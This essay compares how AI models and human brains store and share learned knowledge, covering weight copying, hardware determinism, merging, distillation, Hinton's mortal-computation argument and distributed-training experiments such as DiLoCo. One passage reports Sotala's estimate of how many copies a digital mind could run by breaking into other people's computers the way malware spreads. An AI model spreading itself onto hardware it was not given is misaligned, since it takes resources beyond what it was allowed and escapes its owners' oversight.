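# Copying and knowledge sharing in AI systems, and whether humans could match them

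## What copying and sharing mean for a neural network and for a brain

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether or not it is conscious. The term covers AI systems and would also cover a human brain reproduced on a computer in enough detail to work. An engineer can duplicate a trained AI system by copying a file, and copies of the same system can pool their learning by exchanging numbers. People have to talk, write, demonstrate and practice to pass on what they have learned. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, argues that this difference probably makes large-scale digital computation far better than brains at acquiring knowledge. Whether the advantage is that large, and whether people could ever match it, depends first on where a network and a brain store knowledge.

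### How a network stores what it has learned

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Numbers come in, standing for the words of a question or the pixels of a scan. The network multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to each sum and hands the results to its next layer. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and they start out random. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, trains by guessing the next piece of a text. A program then measures how wrong the guess was and works out, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. The program uses it to make a weight update, the change that this piece of training calls for:

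new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

After many such updates, the network predicts well, though nobody has entered any facts by hand. What it has learned is spread across its weights, and usually no single weight holds a given fact.

A neural network's weights can be stored in a file. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta and Harvard, lists a model with 30.5 billion weights that takes up 61.1 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick, and one with 1.03 trillion that takes up 2.05 terabytes, or two bytes per weight in both cases.

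*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) defines a model as a network's architecture together with its weights. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own current input and working memory. The instance builds this memory as it reads, by computing and saving pairs of number lists for each word or word fragment. In each pair, one list serves as an index and the other holds the content. The instance looks these pairs up when it processes later words. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links from earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers, that feed the prediction at the 101st position in a text.

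The weights normally stay fixed throughout. Two instances of one model therefore have the same training but share nothing from their conversations, and whatever a user tells an instance disappears with its working memory unless someone saves it or trains on it. An instance belongs to a conversation rather than a machine, since one chip can serve several conversations at once and successive steps of a single conversation can run in different data centers. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers likewise holds that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory, not to the hardware.

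### Why the same file behaves the same way elsewhere

Manufacturers design digital computers so that the same program gives the same result on any of them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that the same AI system can therefore run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer, and that a copy can include its memory state as well as its code.

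This holds with a qualification, because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, but it returns 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1. Different types of chip add numbers in different orders. The order can also vary on a single chip under different loads, because a server handles users' requests in batches and the order can depend on the batch size.

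These differences are tiny, but they can change which word a model picks when two are almost equally likely. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models in twelve hardware set-ups, always making the model choose its most likely next word. In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another answer to the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts differed from that word on. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of thirty contest mathematics problems varied across the set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or roughly three problems. The variation on this test disappeared when the researchers switched from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic.

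Engineers can also remove this variation in other ways. The tests in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) held the chip type, software, number format and division of work between chips constant, and the outputs matched to the last bit, even on different physical cards. A method in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gets identical results from a network's main matrix multiplications on three generations of chip. Training can be repeatable too. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), two separate training runs produced identical curves. The variation came from the arithmetic, since the learned content was the same in every copy and the individual chip made no difference.

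### How a brain stores what it has learned

Neurons pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses, which can strengthen or weaken with experience. The physical change that stores a particular memory is called an engram, a term from the early twentieth-century biologist Richard Semon. Engrams are usually thought to be lasting changes in the connections between neurons, and the review *Synapses tagged, memories kept* presents this as understood.

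So far this resembles the weights in a neural network, because early networks borrowed the idea from biology. But nobody knows the format in which the brain stores memories. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson, 2026) describes three rival accounts. Synaptic strengths may hold the memory, which would explain why changes at synapses track learning so closely. Yet fear memories in rodents have returned after experimenters chemically reversed the strengthening, so some researchers look for storage in molecules inside the cell. Others think a memory is stored in a group of neurons and the wiring between them. Their view is supported by experiments in which artificially activating the cells that were active during learning was enough to bring back the learned behavior. Mace and colleagues suspect that there may be no single format. Genes need one because organisms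 have to pass them on, but no such pressure applies to memories.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether memories could be read from a brain's structure. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them. While 70.5% agreed that long-term memory rests mainly on connections and synaptic strengths, only 45.6% thought that a specific memory could, even in theory, be read from a complete static snapshot of a brain, and 32.1% disagreed. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that a well-preserved brain would retain enough information to decode some memories, but answers clustered around 75% and 10%, so few people answered close to the median. Only 7% to 12% of those invited took part, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The paper's comparison with genetics is more telling. Biologists know that three letters of DNA specify one building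 block of a protein, but memory research has no agreed equivalent.

The brain's size, like the unknown format of its memories, is an obstacle to reading a memory out as a file. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* puts the current limit for synapse-level imaging at about one cubic millimeter of tissue, which then takes many person-years to analyze. A human brain is about a million times larger. Even a complete map might not be enough. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* notes that the worm *C. elegans* has roughly 300 neurons, compared with our 86 billion. Biologists have mapped all of the worm's wiring, but according to Mace and colleagues, they still can't explain its behavior well from the map.

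Researchers can make the synapses between engram cells glow in animals, a technique described in *Bridging neurobiological mechanisms and translational applications in cognitive science*, but this shows where a connection is and not what it means. They can also detect signs of a memory while a person recalls it. In the recordings behind *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep*, people watched an episode and later recalled it, and 37 of 626 cells responded selectively to a character. These recordings show the cells' activity but not the stored change underneath. Even a full list of one person's synaptic strengths would not map onto anyone else's brain, because no two brains have the same neurons in the same arrangement.

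### Five channels

Suppose an AI model and a cardiologist have each learned a new diagnostic skill, telling a rare heart-muscle disease from a common one on an ultrasound scan. The model learned it by training on several thousand scans with known outcomes, and the cardiologist learned it over five years in a specialist clinic. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, considered copying, richer communication, minds that exchange thoughts directly, and skill modules that one mind could share with the rest. Together with the ways people already teach, these suggest five channels for passing the skill on.

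The simplest method is to copy the whole mind. A hospital that wants the skill copies the file of weights and starts an instance, which reads scans exactly as well as the original does. The copy also has everything else the original learned, including its errors. Sotala treats copying part of a mind as a special case of this, possible to the extent that a skill can be separated cleanly from the rest. The cardiologist's mind can't be copied this way. Copying it would require whole-brain emulation, a detailed software model of that particular brain that behaves as the brain would.

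Merging combines the weights, or the weight updates, of two or more networks into one. Say a thousand hospitals start with the same model and each trains its copy on its own patients. They send in their weight changes, a central computer averages them, and every copy adds the average to its weights:

shared change = (change 1 + change 2 + … + change 1,000) ÷ 1,000

Each copy now draws on patients it never saw. The method relies on the copies being alike, so that weight number 5,000,000 has the same function in all of them. If only one hospital has seen the rare disease, averaging reduces what its copy learned to a thousandth of its strength, unless the engineers count that copy more heavily. Doctors can't merge what they have learned in this way, because the synapses in one brain don't match up one-to-one with those in another.

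Distillation transfers the skill by training a second network, the student, to imitate the outputs of the trained network, the teacher. For a given scan, the teacher might output probabilities of 80% for the rare disease and 15% for the common one, and the student trains until its own probabilities are close to those. The student can have a quite different architecture because it doesn't use the teacher's weights. This is the method closest to how the cardiologist teaches a trainee, who watches, tries, hears a correction and tries again. Hinton makes the same comparison, and calls education "a slow and painful process".

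People and AI systems can also use a shared store, a collection of text, records or procedures that many minds can read and add to. The cardiologist publishes a case series, and a guideline committee turns it into a checklist. An AI instance can write a note on which measurements indicated the disease, and other instances can load that note into their working memory without any change to their weights. An AI team can also store the raw experience, including every scan and decision, and train other models on it. However, Genewein and colleagues point out that watching someone else's decisions may not give a learner the causal information it needs to make its own.

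A direct link connects minds while they are running. The closest current AI practice is moving an instance's working memory between machines. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes a system in which one group of chips reads the user's input and sends the resulting memory, layer by layer, to another group that writes the answer. Strictly speaking, this is one instance changing machines. The same kind of transfer could in principle give a second instance of the model everything the first had worked out about a patient's scan. It would convey only that reading, because the general skill of reading scans is in the weights. The counterpart for doctors is a brain-to-brain interface, equipment that reads signals from one brain and delivers them to another without speech, writing or gesture. So far it is used only in laboratories.

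### Four measures

We can compare the channels by how much information they carry per second, how accurately it arrives, how much the receiver must still learn, and how many receivers one sender can reach at once.

The gap between AI systems and people is widest in speed. Companies now train models by running many copies on practice tasks while a separate group of chips updates the weights, and the copies need the new weights repeatedly. Jiang and colleagues sent an updated 61.1-gigabyte model to two groups of chips in 0.18 seconds, or about 340 gigabytes a second into each. With *fabric-lib*, sending a trillion-weight model took 1.3 seconds. A lecturer says two or three words a second. This comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, because most of those gigabytes repeat what the receiving copies already had and only a small part is new learning. Even so, chips in one production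 system at Meta sat idle for up to 27% of the running time while waiting for weights.

Faithfulness is how closely the receiver's ability matches the sender's. A copied file gives an exact match. A distilled student may agree with its teacher on common scans but fail on rare ones, and a written guideline leaves out whatever the cardiologist can do but can't explain.

These kinds of transfer also differ in how much the receiver must still learn. Even if the guideline is complete and correct, the doctor who reads it will still need months of seeing patients before they can use the skill. A copied model needs no further training. An instance that loads a note falls somewhere in between, because it can act on the note at once, but every new instance has to read it again.

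People, like AI systems, can share knowledge with many receivers. The weight-transfer method in *LlamaRL* (2025) can send several terabytes of weights to up to thousands of chips in about two seconds. A journal article can inform every cardiologist who reads it, and articles worked this way long before computers. Bedside teaching reaches only a few people at a time, but it is the best human method for passing on the parts of a skill that nobody can write down.

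### Two senses of erosion

The claim that the AI advantage could erode can mean that humans reach the level AI systems have now. If some future technique let the cardiologist give a thousand colleagues the complete ultrasound skill in an afternoon, humans would be close to what copying a model achieves today. The claim can also mean that the gap between humans and AI systems closes, which is much harder because AI systems will keep improving in the meantime.

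Genewein and colleagues expect the gap to widen. They estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, and they argue that the advantages of digital minds grow with it. People also gain from faster computers, but less. They are extrapolating from trends and stress how uncertain the growth rates are. Whether the gap widens also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose copying a skill takes one second and training a doctor takes ten years, and these times later fall to a hundredth of a second and one year. The difference has shrunk by nine years, but the ratio has grown tenfold.

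More compute can raise the speed of transfer and the number of receivers almost without limit, but it cannot improve the other two measures, faithfulness and remaining learning. Copying a model is already exact and leaves the receiver nothing to learn, so humans who reached today's level on those two measures would have closed the gap, even if compute kept growing.

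## The theoretical case that copying gives digital minds a lasting advantage

Models can be copied exactly because of a choice about how to build computers, and Hinton's argument for a lasting digital advantage starts from that choice. For most of his career, though, he expected that making AI work more like the brain would make it smarter. In a June 2026 interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he recalled suddenly realizing that digital systems have something "much better than our brains". He said on a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2026) that the idea began to make him nervous in early 2023.

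### From hardware to shared learning

Engineers designed digital computers to follow a person's instructions exactly. Hinton notes that this takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy, but it means that programs and model weights aren't tied to any one machine. Someone could store a model's weights on tape, destroy every computer that ran it, and later resurrect the model, as Hinton calls it, by building new hardware that carries out the same instructions.

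A machine that learns from examples doesn't need exact instructions, so its designers could give up the separation between program and machine. They could use analog circuits, in which the strength of a current represents a number. A component multiplies a voltage by its own conductance, and joining two wires adds their currents, all at very low power. But no two components are exactly alike. Suppose a network needs to multiply a signal by 1, and the component on this chip lets through 10% more current than it should. Training adjusts the setting until the result is right, which happens at about 0.91. On another chip, where the same component lets through 10% less current than it should, that setting multiplies the signal by 0.82. One such error hardly matters, but a large network would have billions of them. Hinton calls this kind of computing mortal computation, because what the network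 learns works only on the hardware that learned it and dies with that hardware.

Mortal computation also needs a learning method other than backpropagation, the usual way to compute a gradient. Backpropagation works backward from the error through every layer, which requires an accurate description of what each layer did, and an analog chip with unknown quirks can't provide one. In 2022 Hinton proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm as a substitute. It has no backward pass, and each layer learns from how strongly it responds to real and to made-up data. Hinton says backpropagation still scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware.

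Hinton thinks the brain does mortal computation. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) summarizes a January 2026 lecture in which he said that brains therefore use little energy and are inexpensive to build, since a body can grow one without a chip factory. The drawback is that people have to teach each other by demonstration and imitation.

Digital copies can share what they learn by averaging their weight changes, without having to imitate one another. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton calling this method "very democratic." He has also compared the copies to a thousand students who each take one of a university's thousand courses and keep sharing weights, so that after a few years they all know the content of every course. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports a stronger claim he made at a conference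 in May 2023: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." That is true during training, but not of the instances of a released model, whose weights normally stay fixed.

Hinton argues that a large language model contains thousands of times more knowledge than a person because many copies of it take in experience at once. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections and only two or three billion seconds of life in which to set them. A large language model has about a trillion connections, 1% as many, but its copies together get thousands of times more experience than a person does.

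How much of this comes from copying can be worked out. In ordinary training, the copies begin each step with identical weights. Say ten copies each process 100 scans and compute the average gradient over them. Then:

(copy 1's average + copy 2's average + … + copy 10's average) ÷ 10 = average over all 1,000 scans

One machine that went through all 1,000 scans would get the same gradient, apart from rounding, and end the step with the same weights, but it would take longer. So averaging in this way saves time, but it doesn't let a network learn anything from the data that a single machine couldn't. Ten thousand copies that each work for a year collect ten thousand years of experience, far more than a person can collect in a lifetime. When copies train separately for longer before averaging, the equation no longer holds, and we can only find out how well merging works by experiment.

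### Whether digital minds could lose the advantage

The argument applies only while AI stays digital. Genewein and colleagues accept that analog computation could in principle use less energy. If energy became the main cost of running AI, companies would have a reason to switch to analog hardware, and their models might then have to teach each other much as people do.

*Hinton* (the gears to ascension, 2023), a pseudonymous forum post, prompted a short debate about this. One commenter doubted that anyone would switch to analog hardware unless it were several orders of magnitude cheaper, because being able to duplicate a trained model is so valuable. The poster thought an analog chip might not be so hard to copy. An engineer could scan the trained chip, build an inexact replica and then train the replica to imitate the original, which should lose less than teaching a new chip from scratch.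 Neither offered experimental evidence. The second suggestion still weakens a step in Hinton's argument. He infers that if a chip can't be copied exactly, its knowledge can only be passed on by teaching, but inexact copying followed by training may also work.

### What else copies can do

Hinton's argument is about learning. In 2012, Sotala asked more broadly what would make digital minds better than people at achieving their goals, and several of the answers involved copying.

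One advantage is the supply of skilled workers. A child takes two or even three decades to become a productive worker, and Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for the first 18 years in the United States. A copy of a trained mind costs only the hardware to run it. Hardware therefore limits the number of copies, and Sotala tried to estimate how many a mind could run by breaking into other people's computers. A mind that needed 10¹³ operations a second could run about 12,000 copies if it spread no better than the most successful malware of the time and personal computers became a hundred times faster. These assumptions are old and rough. In the projection by Genewein and colleagues, growth in computing matters much more than theft. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for ten years, it would increase by a factor of ten billion, so for every instance that companies can run today,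 they could run more instances than there are people.

Copies might also cooperate better. In a large group of people, one member's contribution hardly changes the result, so each is tempted to let the others do the work. Identical minds built without self-interest would not have that temptation. Being identical isn't enough, though, and Sotala allows that copied human minds might cooperate no better than people do now. People also often misunderstand each other because they attach slightly different ideas to the same word. Copies would communicate more easily because they start with the same ideas.

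Finally, digital minds could share skill modules. In the extreme case Sotala describes, a whole population would rely on a small number of these modules, and each mind would learn only a few things for itself.

According to Sotala, skill transfer, better communication and perfect cooperation all depend to some degree on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. To transfer a skill, for example, somebody first has to find it in the network. Today's networks don't meet this condition well. Hinton describes their weights as a trillion numbers and says "nobody quite knows how they work". But copying a whole mind doesn't require understanding it, and neither does Hinton's method of averaging weight changes, which combines whatever the copies have learned, wherever it is in the network. The drawback of averaging is that nobody can choose to share a skill and leave the errors behind.

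Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind list six advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger memory, the ability to move between computers, lossless replication, and high-bandwidth sharing of experience. Because replication includes an instance's memory, a company could back up an instance halfway through a task and start a thousand more from that point. Any digital system can share its stored experience, but only near-identical instances can exchange the learning signal, such as averaged gradients. The researchers find it plausible that knowledge would eventually build up among such systems much faster than in human culture, where people have to compress what they know into language and others have to unpack it.

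### How many bits copies share

In a July 2025 interview that Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reproduces, Hinton said that a sentence carries on the order of 100 bits, while copies with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits when they average their gradients. He has given different estimates of how much more efficiently copies share information than people do. The figure is "millions of times" in an abstract in University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* and billions in a talk that Stellar Moments summarizes. Either can be right, depending on the model, because a billion bits is ten million times as much as a sentence carries and a trillion bits is ten billion times as much.

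The contrast is starker with the full weights. Linguists have estimated that speech carries about 39 bits a second. For a model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 39 bits per second ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 13,000 years

A person would need more than 11,000 years to recite the weights, but a modern data center can send them in a second or two.

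But this overstates the case badly, because the size of an update is not the amount learned. Suppose one copy trains on a cardiology textbook of 100,000 words. The text has about 600,000 characters, which take up 4.8 million bits at 8 bits each. Training may change every weight a little, so a full update is again 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, more than three million times the size of the book. Yet the update can't contain more about hearts than the book does. Anyone with the old weights, the training program, its settings and the book could compute the same update. In general:

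information learned from the data ≤ information in the data

A person could read the book aloud in about 11 hours, so the human handicap in conveying its content is about 11 hours, not 13,000 years.

The update mainly saves the other copies the work of training on the book, while a doctor who has listened for 11 hours still has most of the studying to do. The game of Go is an extreme example of how much work it can take to find out what a little information implies. Its rules fit on a page, and they already imply everything that the later versions of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned about good moves. Those versions became much better than any person by playing against themselves, which took, as Hinton put it, a large fraction of Google's computers, but a copy gets the result through a file transfer.

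Counting bits also understates how much people communicate, because a listener can supply most of the content from memory. If a doctor says "Treat her like the patient we had on Tuesday", a colleague who was there on Tuesday will know what to do for the next week. A fairer measure is how much the receiver still has to learn. By that measure, copying is still far ahead for skills that take years to acquire, but not for a fact that a colleague can pass on in a sentence.

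### Repeating the same errors

A thousand copies of one model are not a thousand opinions. Suppose a hospital asks many copies to estimate the thickness of a heart wall and averages the answers. If the copies are equally accurate and their errors correlate equally with one another, the average is as good as one from this number of independent readers:

number of copies ÷ (1 + (number of copies − 1) × correlation)

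With no correlation between their errors, a thousand copies are as useful as a thousand independent readers. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies are only as useful as about two independent readers, and so are a million. With a correlation of 1, extra copies add nothing to the first. Averaging weight updates has a similar limit. It evens out chance peculiarities in one hospital's patients, but it won't remove a mistake that every copy inherited from the same original or that the training method produces in all of them.

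Hinton's partial answer is that AI is already better than doctors at diagnosis, particularly when several copies play different roles and talk to each other, as in a system from Microsoft. When a podcast host compared this to getting a second, third and fourth opinion, Hinton objected that the roles made it something more. The roles may well help, since a copy assigned to attack the favored diagnosis might check a measurement that the others skipped. But that copy still can't supply knowledge that is missing from the weights they all share.

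Engineers could train the copies differently so that their errors differ, but this would reduce their advantage somewhat, because averaging works best when copies are alike. Genewein and colleagues describe two possible societies of AI systems that present a similar choice. In one, huge numbers of nearly identical instances share knowledge continuously. In the other, very different specialists interact through something like a market and would have to exchange outputs and records, as people do. Humans vary naturally because no two have had the same training.

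### Work that copies can't divide

Extra copies speed up only the part of a job that they can share out. Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, gives the limit. If a fraction f of the work can be divided among n processors, then:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)

Suppose a research project would take one AI instance 100 weeks. Reading scans takes 95 of those weeks, and any number of copies can split that work. The other five weeks are a series of analyses, each of which depends on the result of the one before. A thousand copies would finish the scans in about a tenth of a week, so the whole project would take 5.1 weeks, a speedup of 19.6 times. A million copies would bring the speedup to just under 20, and no number of copies could raise it beyond 20.

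Sotala also gives the standard reply, from the computer scientist John Gustafson, that in practice people with more processors take on bigger problems. If the sequential part still takes five weeks, the thousand copies could spend the other 95 weeks of the original schedule reading a thousand times as many scans, and would do about 950 times as much work in the same 100 weeks. This is a good reply when more scans are useful. It doesn't help someone who needs the result by next month, and it doesn't shorten delays outside the computer. For example, even a million copies would have to wait five years to learn how patients are doing five years after treatment.

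### What people gain from a narrow channel

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, sees an advantage in the slowness of human communication. According to Genewein and colleagues, he compares how much a mind can process internally with how fast it can take in and give out information. This ratio is high for people, who can think far more than they can say. They therefore have to build detailed models of the world and of one another, and to express themselves in abstractions. A machine with fast input and output may never need these skills, and so may not learn them.

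The cardiologist, for example, can't convey five years of scans in conversation, so she summarizes them in a rule, such as suspecting the rare disease when the heart wall is thick but the heart's electrical signal is weak. A colleague can test that rule, find an exception or try it on another disease. An averaged weight update may improve the reading of scans just as much, but it doesn't give anyone, including the copies, a rule to debate.

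Whether a mind forms abstractions depends on more than how fast it can communicate. Hinton argues that packing an enormous amount of knowledge into relatively few connections forces a network to find deep similarities. He asked GPT-4, which had no web access, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, and it answered that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy. Genewein and colleagues agree that models trained on human data seem able to reason with human abstractions to at least some degree, but they think it's unclear whether this is enough.

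In mathematics, it has become harder to argue that those models borrowed their abstractions from people who had developed them slowly. AI has found mathematical results that people had not, including the proof of a finite-time blowup in the forced Navier–Stokes problem that Genewein and colleagues mention. Digital minds can also communicate slowly if that turns out to be useful. Engineers can make copies explain their findings to each other in short notes and still let them average their weights when that works better, while people can only communicate slowly.

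### Learning from another's record

Genewein and colleagues cite a warning from Ortega and others that watching someone else's decisions may not teach a learner to make its own.

Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients, of whom 500 have the rare disease. Based on bedside observations, the doctor prescribes a drug to 450 of the patients with the disease and 50 of those without it. The record contains the prescriptions and the eventual diagnoses, but not the observations. An AI model trained on it will correctly learn that 90% of the patients who got the drug had the disease. If the model then prescribes the drug to a new patient and treats its own decision as the same evidence as the doctor's, it will estimate a 90% chance that this patient has the disease. The real chance is still 50%, because prescribing a drug doesn't change whether the patient has the disease. The doctor's prescriptions were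 evidence of the disease only because they were based on bedside observations, which the model doesn't have. Training on more records of the same kind would make the model more confident in the 90% estimate without correcting it.

Copies of one AI system are in a better position than this model assumes, because an engineer can save everything an instance received before it acted, so the record omits nothing that influenced the decision. Copies can also learn by acting and share the resulting weight updates, in which case none of them has to learn by watching. The problem is therefore worst when AI learns from human records, which always omit much of what influenced people's decisions.

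However, complete records don't entirely solve this problem, because they contain only the outcomes of what instances did. If every copy always prescribed the drug, their pooled records would hold no information on how such patients do without it, so some copy would have to withhold the drug to find out.

### Copying beside speed, memory and self-modification

Neither Sotala nor Genewein and colleagues name copying as the main advantage. Sotala thinks that most depends on how fast hardware improves and how easy minds are to modify. A mind that runs 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month every year. In the 100-week project, copies couldn't shorten the five weeks of sequential analysis, but a processor twice as fast would halve them. Better algorithms can matter even more than faster hardware. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor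 of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from faster hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms. A digital mind that could improve its own algorithms would gain in a way that running more copies of the old version can't match.

Human organizations also complicate the ranking, and Hinton's comparison of a chatbot with one person leaves them out. According to Sotala, James Bach argued that companies, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that advanced AI would make them stronger without changing their basic nature. Sotala replies that organizations can do more work in parallel by adding people, but they can't think faster, they become less efficient as they grow, and small groups within them can divert them from their goals. They also can't add a person who already knows everything their best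 employee knows.

On balance, copying seems to multiply digital minds' other advantages rather than rival them. An improvement to one digital mind's algorithms can reach every copy the same day, and thousands of copies can each test a different modification while their owner keeps the ones that work. A larger memory is more useful if its contents need to be learned only once. Without improvements from elsewhere, though, copying would add less and less. A thousand copies of a mediocre cardiologist, for example, would still give mediocre diagnoses. Copies could keep collecting experience in parallel, but they would share the same blind spots and have to wait for the same slow experiments.

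## Experiments on moving learned content between AI models

Copies that average their gradients after every training step learn what one machine would have learned from all of their data. But each step then ends with a data transfer about as large as the model, which is slow for copies in different cities. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives an example in which a training step takes 4 seconds and synchronizing over the public internet takes 60, so the chips compute for 6.25% of the time. If the copies synchronize every 500 steps, about every 33 minutes, that figure rises to over 97%. Researchers have therefore tested how much performance copies lose when they train separately for many steps.

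### Averaging often and averaging rarely

With two copies, standard training changes each weight like this:

new weight = old weight − step size × (gradient 1 + gradient 2) ÷ 2

Suppose two hospitals train copies of a network that reads heart scans. One of its weights sets how much the thickness of the heart wall counts toward a diagnosis. The best value is 1 at the first hospital and 2 at the second, perhaps because their scanners differ, and errors in this weight do three times as much damage at the second hospital. If the weight's current value is w, the gradients are:

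gradient 1 = w − 1

gradient 2 = 3 × (w − 2)

At a starting value of 0, the gradients are −1 and −6, which average −3.5. With a step size of 0.1, both copies move to 0.35. They keep taking the same steps until they reach 1.75, where the two gradients cancel out. This value is the best compromise for the two hospitals.

Suppose instead that each hospital trains alone until its copy stops improving, and then they average the copies. The copies reach 1 and 2, so the average is 1.5. Further rounds give the same average, because each copy returns to its own best value. The hospitals' errors are (w − 1)² ÷ 2 and 3 × (w − 2)² ÷ 2. Their total is 0.375 at w = 1.75 and 0.5 at w = 1.5, so averaging rarely has raised the total error by a third.

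DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a compromise that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each copy takes a fixed number of steps alone and then reports how far its weights have moved from the last shared version. The system averages these differences and treats the result as if it were a gradient:

new shared weights = old shared weights − outer step size × average difference

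With an outer step size of 1, this is plain averaging. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so a weight that has moved in the same direction for several rounds moves further.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with standard training on the same amount of text. The DiLoCo copies of the model synchronized every 30 steps. The table shows how much DiLoCo changed the model's error at predicting new text, so a minus sign means DiLoCo did better.

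| Weights in the model | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | no result |

The loss is small and mostly shrinks as models grow, while the copies exchange less than a hundredth as much data. The minus signs don't mean that training apart helps, because a single copy with the same momentum step also beat standard training, by 0.4% at 2.4 billion weights. Some of DiLoCo's good results therefore come from the momentum. Eight copies did about 1.5% worse than that single copy. Error also rose when the copies synchronized less often, though less so in larger models. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes this to the copies drifting apart, as in the hospital example, which makes their average a worse guide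 to the step that closely synchronized copies would have taken.

Later versions send even less data. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), copies send part of their weights at a time and keep training during the transfer. They encode each weight's change in four bits, with no measured loss of performance.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, went further and trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with eight suitable chips could take part. Their method divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for the size of a change and 12 for its position. Sending a whole block at 32 bits per weight would take 131,072 bits:

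4,096 × 32 ÷ (64 × 14) = 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

So the participants sent 146 times less data, and each saved most of what it hadn't sent for later rounds. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then synchronized for about 70 seconds. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, it scored 80.6% to Llama's 84.3%. This isn't a clean test of the method, because the two models used different training data and Llama 2 dates from 2023. But the run shows that copies can build a large model together while sending each other under 1% of the raw update.

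Google's tests in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) make a better comparison, because both methods trained the same kind of model on the same data. Training a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion words or word fragments of text, using eight loosely connected copies, produced average scores of 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests. Standard training scored 70.1 and 58.7, but used about a hundred times the bandwidth. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the separate copies spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for the standard set-up, because a broken chip held up only its own copy.

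This system averages copies without waiting for all of them, and it gives more weight to copies that have processed more data. Averaging too few at once hurt performance. In a test on chips of different speeds, a smaller model scored 54.4 on text when the system waited for all eight copies, 51.4 when it merged whichever copy was ready, and 55.3 when it waited briefly for others to catch up.

*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) pointed out that earlier studies had mostly compared how well models predict text and had rarely tested them after the further training that turns them into assistants. The Google team has since reported that its method doesn't hinder that training.

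### Merging models that trained separately

DiLoCo's copies keep meeting and work on similar text. Engineers often want to combine models that have never met since they left a common base, such as one that a hospital trained on heart scans and another that a clinic trained on lung scans. *No Task Left Behind* (2025) describes task arithmetic, which treats a skill as a list of weight differences and adds these to the base model. In the averaged form:

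skill difference = specialist's weights − base weights

merged weights = base weights + (difference 1 + … + difference n) ÷ n

This takes no further training, and nobody has to share the original data, which is useful if the data are patient records.

However, the changes can conflict. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, heart training raises it to 0.60 and lung training lowers it to 0.42. The changes are +0.10 and −0.08, which average to +0.01, so the merged weight is 0.51. This keeps only a tenth of the adjustment for heart reading and is a small change in the wrong direction for lung reading. Even without a conflict, averaging weakens whatever only one specialist learned.

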